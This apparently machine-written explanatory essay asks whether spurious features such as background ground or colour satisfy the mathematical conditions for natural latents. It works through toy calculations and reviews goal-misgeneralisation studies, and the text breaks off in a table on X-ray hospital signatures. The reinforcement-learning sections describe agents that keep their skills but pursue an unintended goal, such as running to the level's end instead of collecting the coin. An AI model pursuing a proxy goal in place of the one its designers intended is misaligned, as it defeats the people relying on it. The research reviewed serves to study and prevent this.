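# Whether spurious features count as natural latents of their training distribution

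## Natural latents, spurious features and the question between them

A natural latent is a variable that captures what the parts of a system have in common. An observer can learn its value from any single part, and once the observer knows that value, the parts carry no further information about one another. The temperature of a gas is the usual example. John Wentworth and David Lorell proposed these two conditions in their present form in *Natural Latents* (2025), as part of a mathematical account of when different minds, human or artificial, can translate their concepts into one another's terms.

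In machine learning, a spurious feature is one that predicts the correct answer in the training examples but stops predicting it when conditions change. For example, if nearly every cow in the training photographs stands on grass and nearly every camel on sand, a classifier can label most of the animals correctly from the ground alone. A classifier that does this will mistake a cow on a beach for a camel.

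Almost any patch of these photographs shows whether the animal stands on grass or sand, much as almost any small part of a gas shows the temperature of the whole. Knowing the type of ground also accounts for much of what the patches have in common. Wentworth and Lorell state both of their conditions relative to a probability distribution, and the ground might satisfy them in the distribution of this training set. If it does, a definition they offer as a guide to shared concepts also admits a feature that can lead to a familiar classification error.

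### The two conditions

The observables, $X_1, \dots, X_n$, are the parts into which the data is divided before the conditions are applied. They might be chunks of a gas, patches of a picture or rolls of a die. A latent, $\Lambda$, is a variable added to a model to explain the observables. It need not correspond to anything measured directly.

Mediation is the condition that the observables are independent of one another given the latent:

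$$P[X_1, \dots, X_n \mid \Lambda] = \prod_j P[X_j \mid \Lambda]$$

Wentworth and Lorell call a latent of this kind a mediator. Any information that two observables share has to pass through it. Real data rarely satisfy the equation exactly, so the two researchers measure the error in bits, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another) between the true joint distribution and the one that the equation would give. With only two observables, this divergence equals $I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$, the information that one observable still carries about the other once the latent is known.

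Redundancy is the condition that each observable alone determines the latent. In its approximate form it reads

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \epsilon \quad \text{for every } i$$

where $H(\Lambda \mid X_i)$ is the entropy of the latent given one observable, that is, the average uncertainty in bits that remains about $\Lambda$ after someone has looked at $X_i$ and nothing else. A latent that meets this condition is a redund. A natural latent is both a mediator and a redund.

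In a gas at thermal equilibrium, two well-separated chunks have the same temperature. The temperature is redundant because a careful measurement of either chunk gives it. It also mediates between the chunks, because an observer who knows it learns almost nothing more about the positions and velocities of the molecules in one chunk from those in the other. The chaotic motion of the molecules wipes out other correlations.

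Either condition is easy to meet alone, so they are only restrictive together. A constant is always a redund, since there is nothing to learn about it, and $X_1$ is always a mediator between $X_1$ and $X_2$, since once $X_1$ is known, $X_2$ adds no information about it. Wentworth and Lorell give the colour of a bicycle as an example of a redund, because any small patch of a photograph of the bicycle shows the colour. They do not claim that the colour is a natural latent over the patches, and it might not be, since the patches also share the light, the focus and the outline of the frame. Much the same applies to the ground under a cow, which may be a redund without being a natural latent.

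Exact natural latents require an unusual kind of distribution. With two observables, redundancy means that some function of the first equals some function of the second, $f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, with probability 1. Mediation requires the two observables to be independent given that common value. The possible pairs of values therefore fall into separate blocks, within which the observables are independent, and the natural latent is the label of the block. Pairs that combine values from different blocks never occur in the exact case and must be rare in the approximate case. This is why a set of photographs with a strict association between animal and ground is a promising place to look for unwanted natural latents.

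### Why a mediator determines a redund

Wentworth and Lorell's central theorem connects the two conditions even when different latents satisfy them. Let $M$ be any mediator over a set of observables and $R$ any redund over the same observables. Then $M$ determines $R$, up to an error that depends on how well each latent meets its own condition:

$$H(R \mid M) \le \epsilon_{\text{med}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{red}}$$

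The intuition is easiest to see with two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$. Both contain the value of $R$, so they share that information. $M$ contains all the information they share, so an observer who knows $M$ also knows $R$.

Wentworth and Lorell prove the bound by manipulating graphs. *Stability of natural latents in information theoretic terms* offers an algebraic alternative, and a derivation of that sort takes only a few lines. The uncertainty about $R$ given $M$ splits into what $X_1$ would resolve and what it would leave:

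$$H(R \mid M) = I(R; X_1 \mid M) + H(R \mid X_1, M)$$

The last term is at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$, because $X_1$ alone nearly determines $R$. For the other term, adding $X_2$ to $R$ can only increase the information about $X_1$, so

$$I(R; X_1 \mid M) \le I(X_2; X_1 \mid M) + I(R; X_1 \mid X_2, M)$$

The first term on the right is the mediation error. The second cannot exceed the uncertainty about $R$ that remains after seeing $X_2$, which is again at most $\epsilon_{\text{red}}$. The total is therefore one mediation error plus two redundancy errors.

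Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the size of the errors with a coin whose bias is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. Carol flips the coin 1,000 times and takes the median, which shows the side that came up more often, then repeats this with another 1,000 flips. The bias is an exact mediator between the two batches. The median of the first batch is an approximate redund because the first batch determines it exactly and the second leaves an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about it, nearly all of it from coins that are close to fair. By the theorem, the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. The derivation above tightens this to 0.058 bits because only one of the two redundancy errors is above zero.

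Natural latents over the same observables are unique up to isomorphism, meaning that any two hold the same information, possibly under different names. If $\Lambda_1$ and $\Lambda_2$ are both natural latents, then $\Lambda_1$ determines $\Lambda_2$, because $\Lambda_1$ is a mediator and $\Lambda_2$ is a redund. Swapping their roles shows that $\Lambda_2$ also determines $\Lambda_1$. In the approximate case, each leaves only a small, bounded uncertainty about the other.

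For cows and camels, this means that if the ground and the species were each a natural latent over the same observables, each would determine the other, and camels on grass would be almost absent from the training set. If camels on grass are common, at most one of the two can be a natural latent over those observables. In either case, the definition cannot pick out both as distinct concepts.

The theorem also implies that a natural latent is the smallest mediator, because every mediator determines it, and the largest redund, because it determines every redund. For this reason, Wentworth and Lorell suggest that many optimised systems will represent natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a narrow channel benefits from keeping the smallest sufficient summary, and a system that has to withstand the loss of individual inputs benefits from tracking the information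 that all its inputs share. Wentworth and Lorell present this argument as an intuition, not a theorem. If it is right, it applies to a natural latent of a biased training set as much as to the temperature of a gas, and a network would benefit from representing the ground.

### Agreement on one distribution

Wentworth and Lorell frame their result as a question about two agents, Alice and Bob, who each model the same observables. The difficulty, as the philosopher W. V. O. Quine pointed out, is that two theories can make identical predictions about everything observable and still differ completely in their internal structure. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whatever latent he uses, provided only that his latent mediates between the observables.

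If Alice's latent is natural, it is guaranteed to be a function of Bob's, because every mediator determines a natural latent. Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice's latent is a mediator too, and under that assumption only a natural latent gives this guarantee. Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ as his latent, since each is trivially a mediator. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of $X_1$ alone and also of $X_2$ alone, which is the redundancy condition.

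The guarantee rests on two assumptions about what the agents have in common. They must divide the data into the same observables, and they must assign the same probabilities to those observables:

$$P[X \mid \text{Alice's model}] = P[X \mid \text{Bob's model}]$$

The two agents may disagree about other things in the world, but a person and an image classifier often disagree about the pictures themselves. Someone who grew up near the coast expects to see a cow on a beach now and then, while a model that has learned only from the training set gives such pictures almost no probability. The theorem doesn't establish whether these two can translate each other's concepts. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, an earlier review of the claim that different minds converge on the same abstractions, argued informally for a similar view, that how closely AI systems' concepts match human ones will probably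 depend heavily on how closely their input data and knowledge match. Exact agreement is also a demanding assumption, and Wentworth (2024), in *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures*, reported that small changes to the distribution can make the result fail.

An earlier, stochastic definition doesn't require each observable to fix the latent's value. Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen, in *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent*, described a fatal flaw in the original proof that a deterministic natural latent exists whenever a stochastic one does. Lorell (2026) then gave a machine-checked proof in *Redux: (∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*. The new bound multiplies the errors by 1,771, a factor that contributors later cut to 96. Even at 96, a total stochastic error of 0.01 bits guarantees only that the deterministic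 error stays below about 1 bit, which is too loose to be useful for a yes-or-no feature. Checking the deterministic conditions directly is therefore better for spurious features.

### Spurious features, core features and shortcuts

Researchers define "spurious" in several overlapping ways. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a ground-truth distribution of observations, which nobody can access, from the distorted distribution that the training data actually come from. A correlation between a target and a task-irrelevant feature can arise in either distribution. Distorted sampling might produce it, as when a photographer happens to visit only camels in the desert. Or it might already exist in the ground truth, as with cows, which spend most of their time on grass.

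Other definitions depend on what happens after training, and *Beyond Distribution Shift* (2023) compares two of them. Geirhos and colleagues (2020) count a feature as spurious if it holds in standard benchmarks but fails in more challenging test conditions, while Wiles and colleagues (2021) describe attributes that are correlated in the training data but independent in the test data. *Beyond Distribution Shift* argues that a definition based only on distribution shift cannot separate harmful spurious features from benign ones. A network may ignore a feature that is hard to learn, in which case the feature's disappearance from the test data does not hurt its performance.

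Here, a core feature is the feature that a task's designers want a model to use, such as the shape of the animal. A spurious feature predicts the label in the training distribution but stops doing so under changes that the designers care about. A shortcut is a model's decision rule that relies on a spurious feature. The ground is a spurious feature even if no model relies on it, in which case there is no shortcut.

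Most of the well-known cases involve image classifiers, but the problem extends to language models. *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raises this concern about training on human preferences. A developer wants a model to choose the most helpful, harmless and honest action, but the model may be choosing by other features that happened to accompany such actions in training.

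Calling a feature spurious requires a label, a change of distribution and some view of which changes matter, while calling a latent natural requires only a set of observables and a single distribution. The natural latent conditions don't involve the label unless someone chooses to include it among the observables. A feature can therefore be both natural and spurious, and proving that it is natural would not settle whether it is spurious.

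Applying the conditions to the ground-truth distribution instead of the training distribution would help when a spurious association comes from sampling, as with the camels that appear in deserts because of where the photographer travelled. It would not help with the cows, because better sampling cannot remove an association that already exists in the world and counts as spurious only because of the task someone has in mind.

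### Three ways to divide the data

Wentworth and Lorell assume that the agents can agree on some way to break the data into observables. They usually picture parts that lie apart in space or time, though the mathematics does not require it. For a physical system such as a gas, that picture leaves fairly little room for choice. A training set leaves more, and at least three divisions are reasonable:

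- the regions of one image;
- an image and its label;
- several examples from one source, such as photographs from a single farm.

The table applies each of them to the animal photographs, on the assumption that ground and species usually go together but sometimes come apart.

| Observables | The ground (spurious) | The species (core) |
|---|---|---|
| Regions of one photograph | Close to a redund; doubtful as a mediator | Not a redund, since many regions contain no part of the animal |
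| A photograph and its label | Misses redundancy whenever the label leaves the ground uncertain | A natural latent, if the photograph settles the label |
| Several photographs from one farm | A redund, if the farm has one kind of ground | A redund only if the farm keeps one species |

When a picture is divided into regions, the background meets the redundancy condition more easily than the animal does, because it is spread over more of them. The animal may occupy only a small part of the photograph, and a patch of sky or sand gives little information about the species beyond what the type of background already suggests. Mediation is the obstacle for the background, because neighbouring patches still share the season, the time of day and the quality of the lens even once a viewer knows that the picture shows grass. A natural latent over the regions, if one exists, would have to include all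 of that. The size of the regions also matters, since a patch of a few pixels may be too small to distinguish dry grass from sand.

Suppose the two observables are an image and its label $Y$, and the image determines the label, so that $H(Y \mid \text{image}) = 0$. The label is then an exact natural latent. It satisfies redundancy because the image and the label each determine it. It satisfies mediation because, given $Y$, the second observable has no uncertainty left and so cannot depend on the image. By uniqueness, every other exact natural latent over the pair is equivalent to the label, so the ground qualifies only if label and ground determine each other throughout the training set.

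The species is the natural latent here because the annotators labeled the photographs by species. If they had written "cow" on every picture with grass in it, the same argument would have made the ground the natural latent. Dividing the data this way recovers whatever variable the labels record, provided the image shows it, so it cannot give independent evidence that the variable is a good concept.

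Grouping several examples from one source into each observable shifts the focus from the content of a picture to the properties of its source. Suppose photographs come from two farms in equal numbers, and grass appears in 90% of the pictures from one farm and 10% of those from the other. The pictures are independent once an observer knows the farm, so the farm is an exact mediator, and whether it is a natural latent depends only on how well each observable reveals it. If each observable is a single picture, and the presence of grass is the only clue, the redundancy error is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1. If each observable is a batch of ten pictures from the same farm, the error falls to about 0.003 bits. Batching therefore turns "which farm" from a poor natural latent into an excellent one, even though the farms and pictures are unchanged.

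Wentworth and Lorell also group observables. They note that their error bounds for 1,000 rolls of a die of unknown bias are poor when each roll is a separate observable, and that treating the first 500 and the last 500 rolls as two observables will probably give much better bounds. Grouping is a legitimate way to find a die's bias, but it finds a farm's habits just as effectively.

The batches in this last division reveal something only when something about their source is uncertain. If every picture came independently from a single farm whose habits everyone already knew, the batches would already be independent, and the only natural latent would be a constant. A training set that pools several sources has this uncertainty, but the same pictures shuffled together, with no record of which came from where, do not form such batches.

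### What the cases can establish

No published work appears to apply the mediation and redundancy conditions to a dataset with a known shortcut, or to argue in full that such a feature can be a natural latent of its training distribution. Some readers of the early posts on natural latents came close to making this argument. One objected that entirely arbitrary things could satisfy the conditions. Another pointed out that if "good" is a natural abstraction, then "looks good on the surface but is actually bad" may be one too, so someone still has to tell the two apart inside a trained model. The second objection is closer to the shortcut problem because it concerns two features that agree in most cases an evaluator sees.

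There is a parallel result for causal abstraction, a framework for deciding whether a neural network implements a given algorithm. Its tests intervene on the network's internal activity and compare the effects with those of changing a variable in the algorithm. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a class of spurious features passes these tests. In experiments on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, a standard search method found such features, which made it seem that the network implemented them. "Spurious" there means that the network does not really implement the feature, whereas a classifier can really use a spurious feature such as the ground. The result is a precedent for a formal test admitting more than its users intended, but it is not evidence about natural latents.

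For natural latents, the charge that the definition admits spurious features could mean any of three things:

- The spurious feature is a redund. Every observable reveals it, but it may leave much of what the observables share unexplained.
- The spurious feature is a natural latent by itself. Every observable reveals it, and the observables are independent given its value.
- The spurious feature is part of a larger natural latent. Some natural latent exists over the observables, and the spurious feature is a function of it.

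Any feature that is a natural latent by itself is also a redund, by definition. If the distribution has a natural latent, the mediator theorem makes every redund a function of it, and therefore part of it. If the spurious feature misses redundancy by $r$ bits and the natural latent misses mediation by $m$ bits, the natural latent determines the feature to within $m + 2r$ bits. Conversely, any function of a natural latent is a redund, because an observable that reveals the whole latent also reveals any function of it. A redund can therefore fail to be part of a natural latent only when the distribution has no natural latent, and the definition does not guarantee that a particular dataset has one.

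The claims would have quite different consequences for Wentworth and Lorell's programme. Showing that the ground is a redund over patches of a photograph would be a modest finding, since the colour of a bicycle is also one and that isn't considered a problem. Showing that the ground is a natural latent by itself would be far more damaging. By uniqueness, the species would then either coincide with the ground throughout the training distribution or fail to be a natural latent over those observables, and the natural latent would be the feature that the designers wanted a model to ignore.

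The remaining possibility, which is harder to judge, is that a natural latent over some set of observables contains both the ground and the species, just as the temperature of a gas contains the answer to whether it is above 50°C. Two agents with the same predictions could then translate the whole latent and recover both features from it. However, the conditions would not determine which feature the word "cow" refers to, and a network could represent the entire latent accurately and still classify by the grass.

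## Two features that agree always or almost always

A spurious feature can mislead a model only if it usually agrees with the core feature during training. A small artificial dataset lets us vary that agreement and calculate the approximation errors exactly. The figures follow directly from the definitions of mediation and redundancy, and the dataset is not taken from a published source.

### Shape and colour in two halves of an image

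The two observables, $X_1$ and $X_2$, are the left and right halves of an image. Both halves show the same shape $S$, a circle or a square, and the same colour $C$, red or blue. All other detail in one half is independent of the other half. Half of the images show circles, and half are red. Circles tend to be red and squares tend to be blue, and an image follows this pattern with probability $r$. At $r = 0.5$ the colour gives no information about the shape, and at $r = 1$ it determines the shape. Suppose the designers want a classifier to recognise shapes, so that shape is the core feature and colour is the spurious one.

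The pair $(S, C)$ is an exact natural latent at every value of $r$. Each half shows both features, so the redundancy errors are zero. Given both features, only independent detail remains in the two halves, so the mediation error is also zero.

Colour alone also has a redundancy error of zero, but the two halves still have the shape in common after an observer learns the colour. The mediation error is therefore the uncertainty that remains about the shape:

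$$I(X_1; X_2 \mid C) = H(S \mid C) = -r \log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

The same calculation with the letters exchanged gives the error of shape alone.

| Agreement $r$ | Entropy of the pair (bits) | Mediation error of the pair | Mediation error of colour alone | Mediation error of shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.469 | 0 | 0.469 | 0.469 |
| 0.95 | 1.286 | 0 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
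| 0.99 | 1.081 | 0 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The errors separate good candidates from bad ones. For example, whether an image follows the usual pattern is also a redund, since either half reveals it, but it leaves a full bit unexplained at every $r$. Colour and shape, however, have equal errors in every row. Swapping the two features throughout the dataset would leave the distribution unchanged, so no calculation on the distribution alone could determine which one the designers intended.

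Real features are rarely so symmetrical, but the asymmetries need not favour the core feature. In general, the two mediation errors differ by $H(S) - H(C)$, so the feature with more entropy has the smaller error. Suppose that each colour comes in two equally common shades, visible in both halves and unrelated to the shape. At $r = 0.99$, colour with its shade still has a mediation error of 0.081 bits, but the error for shape rises to 1.081 bits because knowing the shape leaves the shade unexplained. A detailed background could likewise have a smaller error than a yes-or-no label.

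Whether colour counts as an approximate natural latent by itself depends on how much error one accepts. At $r = 0.9$ it misses almost a third of the information in the pair, which makes it a poor summary. At $r = 0.99$ it misses about 7%, and anyone who accepts errors of a tenth of a bit would have to accept both colour and shape as natural latents. The more damaging objection to the definition is that a spurious feature can be a natural latent by itself. This is true of this dataset when the two features agree almost perfectly, but only because they are then nearly the same variable. When they agree less often, colour is only part of a larger natural latent.

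At $r = 1$ there are no blue circles or red squares. Shape, colour and the pair are then equivalent variables, as the isomorphism of natural latents requires, and nothing in the distribution determines which one is natural. They differ only on images that the distribution rules out. Wentworth and Lorell's guarantee of translation still holds. If one agent thinks in shapes and another in colours, "circle" translates into "red" without error unless they see a blue circle.

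### Common information, and what noise does to it

Suppose now that each half shows the wrong colour in 1% of images, independently of the other half. If shape and colour agree perfectly, the shape is still an exact natural latent. Otherwise there is no exact natural latent, because neither half gives the true colour with certainty and the shape doesn't fully explain the agreement between the colours shown in the two halves. The shape and true colour together are still an approximate natural latent. They remain an exact mediator, and at $r = 0.5$, where the shape doesn't help predict the colour, they miss redundancy by 0.081 bits. The same figure appears in the table at $r = 0.99$ because both are the uncertainty of an event with a 1% chance.

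Two quantities from the 1970s explain why so little noise matters so much. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much information two people could both extract with certainty, each from their own observation. Kleinman, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Gács-Körner Common Information Variational Autoencoder*, give the definition as

$$C_{GK}(X_1; X_2) = \max_Z H(Z) \quad \text{subject to} \quad Z = f(X_1) = g(X_2)$$

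where $f$ and $g$ are deterministic functions. The constraint on $Z$ is exact redundancy. If the possible pairs of values fall into separate blocks, the most informative $Z$ is the label of the block. With clean colours there are two blocks, red and blue. Once a half can misreport its colour, red on the left sometimes occurs with blue on the right, the blocks merge, and the common information about colour falls from 1 bit to 0. It makes no difference whether the misreports are frequent or rare, only that they are possible. Wentworth's result about tiny mixtures of distributions describes a similar fragility.

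Aaron Wyner approached the problem from the other side in 1975 and asked how much information it takes to account for everything the observations share:

$$C_W(X_1; X_2) = \min_W I(W; X_1, X_2) \quad \text{subject to} \quad I(X_1; X_2 \mid W) = 0$$

This constraint is exact mediation. The ordinary mutual information $I(X_1; X_2)$ always lies between the two quantities, since two observers cannot extract more than they share and an explanation cannot contain less. An exact natural latent exists precisely when all three are equal. For the colour alone, leaving the shape aside, they come to:

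| Bits | Clean colour | Colour misreported 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Gács–Körner common information | 1 | 0 |
| Mutual information | 1 | 0.860 |
| Wyner common information | 1 | 0.979 |

The noisy colours still share most of a bit of information, though none of it can be recovered with certainty from either half alone. Wyner's solution for two-valued variables shows that here the true colour is the exact mediator that carries the least information, so no other exact mediator would lower the third figure.

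In the noiseless dataset, all three quantities equal the entropy of the pair at every value of $r$. They measure how much the halves share without dividing it into shape and colour. Kleinman and colleagues ran into the same limit when they trained a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses data into a few variables and reconstructs the data from them, to separate what two views share from what is unique to each. On one set of simple shapes, the paired views differed only in horizontal and vertical position, and the network sorted the factors correctly. The theorem behind the method guarantees that sufficiently flexible networks can separate the common factors, as a block, from the rest. Kleinman and colleagues note that the method may not separate the common factors from one another, and in the toy dataset shape and colour would both be common factors.

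### What approximation costs

The post *Introduction*, which opens a 2026 series on natural latents in Gaussian distributions, connects this older literature to the natural latent conditions. The series measures redundancy more leniently than the deterministic condition does. Instead of counting all the uncertainty about the latent that remains after seeing one observable, it counts only the part that the other observable would remove. For any latent over any two observables, the errors then satisfy an identity:

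$$I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) + I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(X_1; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

The proof uses only the chain rule for mutual information. One redundancy error is $I(\Lambda; X_1 \mid X_2) = I(\Lambda; X_1, X_2) - I(\Lambda; X_2)$, and the other is $I(\Lambda; X_2 \mid X_1) = I(\Lambda; X_2) + I(X_1; X_2 \mid \Lambda) - I(X_1; X_2)$. The $I(\Lambda; X_2)$ terms cancel when the two are added.

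If mediation is exact, the last term of the identity is zero, and the redundancy errors add up to at least the gap between Wyner's quantity and the mutual information. For the noisy colour that gap is 0.119 bits, or about 0.06 per half, and the true colour attains this minimum. This is consistent with the earlier figure of 0.081 bits, which also includes the 0.021 bits of uncertainty an observer would still have after seeing both halves.

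For two Gaussian variables with correlation $\rho$, an exact mediator must miss redundancy by at least $\frac{1}{2}\log_2(1+\rho)$ bits for one of the variables. This minimum rises as the variables become more alike, approaching half a bit as $\rho$ approaches 1, but it is zero when they are identical. Two long runs of rolls from a die of unknown bias illustrate the half bit. Someone who has seen one run would double their sample by seeing the second, which halves the variance of their estimate of the bias and so gives them half a bit of information about it, however long the runs are.

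A latent can do better by leaving some of the agreement unexplained. If $m$ is the mediation error that one is willing to tolerate, the smallest achievable redundancy error per variable is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\frac{1+\rho}{1+\rho_m}$$

where $\rho_m$ is the correlation at which two Gaussian variables share exactly $m$ bits. The proof that no latent can beat this relies on a solution by Sula and Gastpar to a relaxed version of Wyner's problem. At $\rho = 0.9$, accepting a mediation error of 0.08 bits lowers the redundancy error from 0.46 to 0.26. The best balance makes both errors about 0.18 bits, so anyone who insists on errors smaller than that will find no natural latent over those two variables.

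The half-bit minimum does not carry over to features with two values. For the noisy colour, the minimum shrinks toward zero as misreports become rarer. A crisp feature can therefore come much closer to being an exact natural latent than a graded one such as brightness, whichever one the designers want. *Introduction* acknowledges that the real world isn't even approximately Gaussian and that it is unclear how much these results reveal about the general case.

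*Introduction* also previews a result that may matter more for shortcuts. When two Gaussian observables share many components, the best approximate natural latent keeps the strongly correlated ones and drops the weak ones entirely. Something similar happens in the toy dataset at $r = 0.99$ if only the colour is noisy. Shape alone then misses mediation by 0.041 bits and satisfies redundancy exactly, while colour alone misses mediation by 0.081 bits and redundancy by 0.021. The noise breaks the tie in favour of the feature that both halves show more clearly, which here is the core feature. If only the shape were noisy, colour would be favoured by the same margin.

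### A coin at the end of every level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent in conditions close to $r = 1$ and then separated the two features. They used CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts at the left of a level and avoids obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The game generates new levels automatically, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a few of them. The agent was trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. The only reward was 10 points for touching the coin.

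In every training level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" therefore described the same behaviour, although the reward depended only on the coin. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent in levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. It still ran and jumped competently, but it generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end. They call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent kept its skills but used them to pursue the wrong goal.

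An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes hit it by accident, which makes raw scores hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment and tested their agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, while a simple program that always moved right, with or without a jump, collected it in 55.50%. They think the agent's small advantage may come from its skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw it jump against the final wall with the coin visible behind it. Langosco and colleagues also found that their agent missed the coin somewhat less often than a policy that could not see the coin. These results are consistent with at most a slight attraction to the coin.

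The agent's two components, an actor that chooses the moves and a critic that estimates future reward, learned different goals. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates on 950 images from different stages of levels. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers made the final wall permeable, the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall, but the actor went through the wall and kept moving right in all 114 cases where it got that far. Training had thus left at least three goals indistinguishable: reaching the coin, reaching the wall and moving right.

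According to Wentworth and Lorell's intuition about optimised systems, a network should tend to represent natural latents. If the coin and the end of the level are one variable for an agent, it needs only one representation of them, which need not contain anything that would identify a coin elsewhere. This is consistent with *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which studied CoinRun agents that could ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. Help improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state requested it only after the agent had made mistakes. Further investigation suggested that the internal state did not represent the coin at all.

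### Colour or shape, when training does not decide

If two features agree throughout training, something other than the training distribution must determine which one the agent follows. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, which suggests a preference for colour over shape.

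Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, examined that preference by training more than 1,000 agents in a simplified version of the maze. In one experiment they trained 100 agents on the yellow line, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights and the sequence of mazes. Most of the agents preferred the yellow gem to a red line. But when the choice was between the yellow gem and a green line, many chose the line and others still chose the gem. The agents receive images as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow combines red and green, so an agent could learn to detect the target through either channel. Ramanauskas and Şimşek argue that agents that had learned to use the green channel followed the green line, so their apparent preference for shape was really a preference for one channel. This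 channel preference accounted for only about half of the variation between agents ($R^2 = 0.56$). Still, features that agree perfectly form a single variable, and that variable can fit descriptions few designers would have listed, such as "bright in the green channel" alongside "yellow" and "line".

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found the opposite preference. They trained agents in mazes to reach a single kind of object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then offered them pairs of other objects. Shape influenced the agents' choices more than colour did, and crosses were the most influential shape. The choices were also largely consistent, although training had not required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects. A model that gives each object a single score predicted which object in a pair an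 agent would choose more often, and it was correct for about 90% of the pairs held back from fitting.

Some of the agents then trained on a different target in a second stage, and they kept their earlier preferences, even for features the new target lacked. If the two targets shared a feature, the agents valued it more, and the new target's other feature much less, than they otherwise would have. Reversing the order of the stages could change the outcome significantly. Two agents with the same final training distribution can therefore treat its coinciding features differently because of what each learned before. The natural latents of the final distribution contain no information about that history, so even a complete account of them would not have predicted what Brown and Young's agents did outside training.

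### How many exceptions are enough

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on sets of levels in which the coin was sometimes placed at random. Placing it at random in just 2% of the levels greatly reduced the failure, and larger shares reduced it further. In terms of natural latents, the 2% case is a small change to the distribution. If a randomly placed coin were equally likely to be in any of 32 places, an observer who knew where the level ended would have an average uncertainty of only 0.23 bits about the coin's position.

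*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a different remedy for the same game. In training, the coin's position varied uniformly over the last 20% of the level, and the agents later collected coins anywhere in a level. If the coin had 32 possible places, about six would lie in that stretch, so knowing where the level ends would leave about 2.6 bits of uncertainty about the coin's position. Both this method and rare exceptions across the whole level worked, although the approximation errors they create differ by a factor of ten.

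Two per cent isn't a general threshold. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) varied the share of exceptions from 0.001% to 10% in three simple maze games. In one game a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner, and in another the cheese was usually on a dish. With ordinary training, exceptions in about 1% of levels were enough to prevent the failure in the dish game. It took about 10% in the corner game and in a third game with keys and chests.

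Their theoretical argument explains why a small share of exceptions may have no effect. Suppose the best possible score in a level is 1 and the worst is 0. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each exception. If exceptions make up a share $\alpha$ of the levels, its average loss is at most $\alpha$. Training that stops within $\epsilon$ of the best average score can therefore end with this agent whenever $\alpha \le \epsilon$. The argument shows only that the failure is possible, since it doesn't model which goal is easier to learn.

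In the toy dataset, colour alone has a mediation error of 0.081 bits when 1% of examples are exceptions and 0.469 bits when 10% are. The failures in the maze games extend well into this range, where colour would be a mediocre natural latent at best. A feature can therefore drive an agent's behaviour without being close to a natural latent by itself, and a test of naturalness with a strict threshold would miss some of the features that cause shortcuts.

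Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested training methods that select levels by regret, the difference between the agent's score and the best achievable score. An agent that heads for the corner has high regret in levels with the cheese elsewhere, so these methods show it those levels more often. Their strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best score exactly, prevented most of the failure at every nonzero share of exceptions they tested. With no exceptions, the approach could work only if the edits could create some.

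Armstrong and colleagues obtained the missing information in another way. After training with every coin at the end of the level, their system explored 50 levels with moved coins without receiving any reward. It then formed two hypotheses about the goal, reaching the right-hand end or getting the coin, and showed a person a typical image of success under each. The person chose one. After further training on the chosen hypothesis, the agent collected 71.70% of the moved coins, up from 59.13%. When nobody chose and the agent pursued both goals at once, it collected 65.42%. These results come from a company's own proprietary algorithm on a single game, and even the best agent missed more than a quarter of the coins. The person's choice supplied one bit of information. One bit is also the least that anyone could add to a dataset with $r = 1$ to settle whether its label means shape or colour.

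## Hospital signatures in chest X-rays

In the toy dataset, each half of an image showed both the shape and the colour. On a chest X-ray, however, pneumonia may appear only as a cloudy patch in one lung, whereas a hospital's equipment and procedures can affect the whole image. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed that image classifiers can identify which hospital an X-ray came from and that they use this information when predicting pneumonia. The redundancy condition depends on which parts of an image reveal the hospital, and the study also offers some evidence about this.

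### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech and colleagues gathered 158,323 frontal chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a convolutional neural network, a common type of image classifier, to identify which of these three sources each X-ray came from. It was almost always right on X-rays held back from training.

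| Source | X-rays | Patients | Share with pneumonia | Source correctly named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 112,120 | 30,805 | 1.2% | 99.95% |
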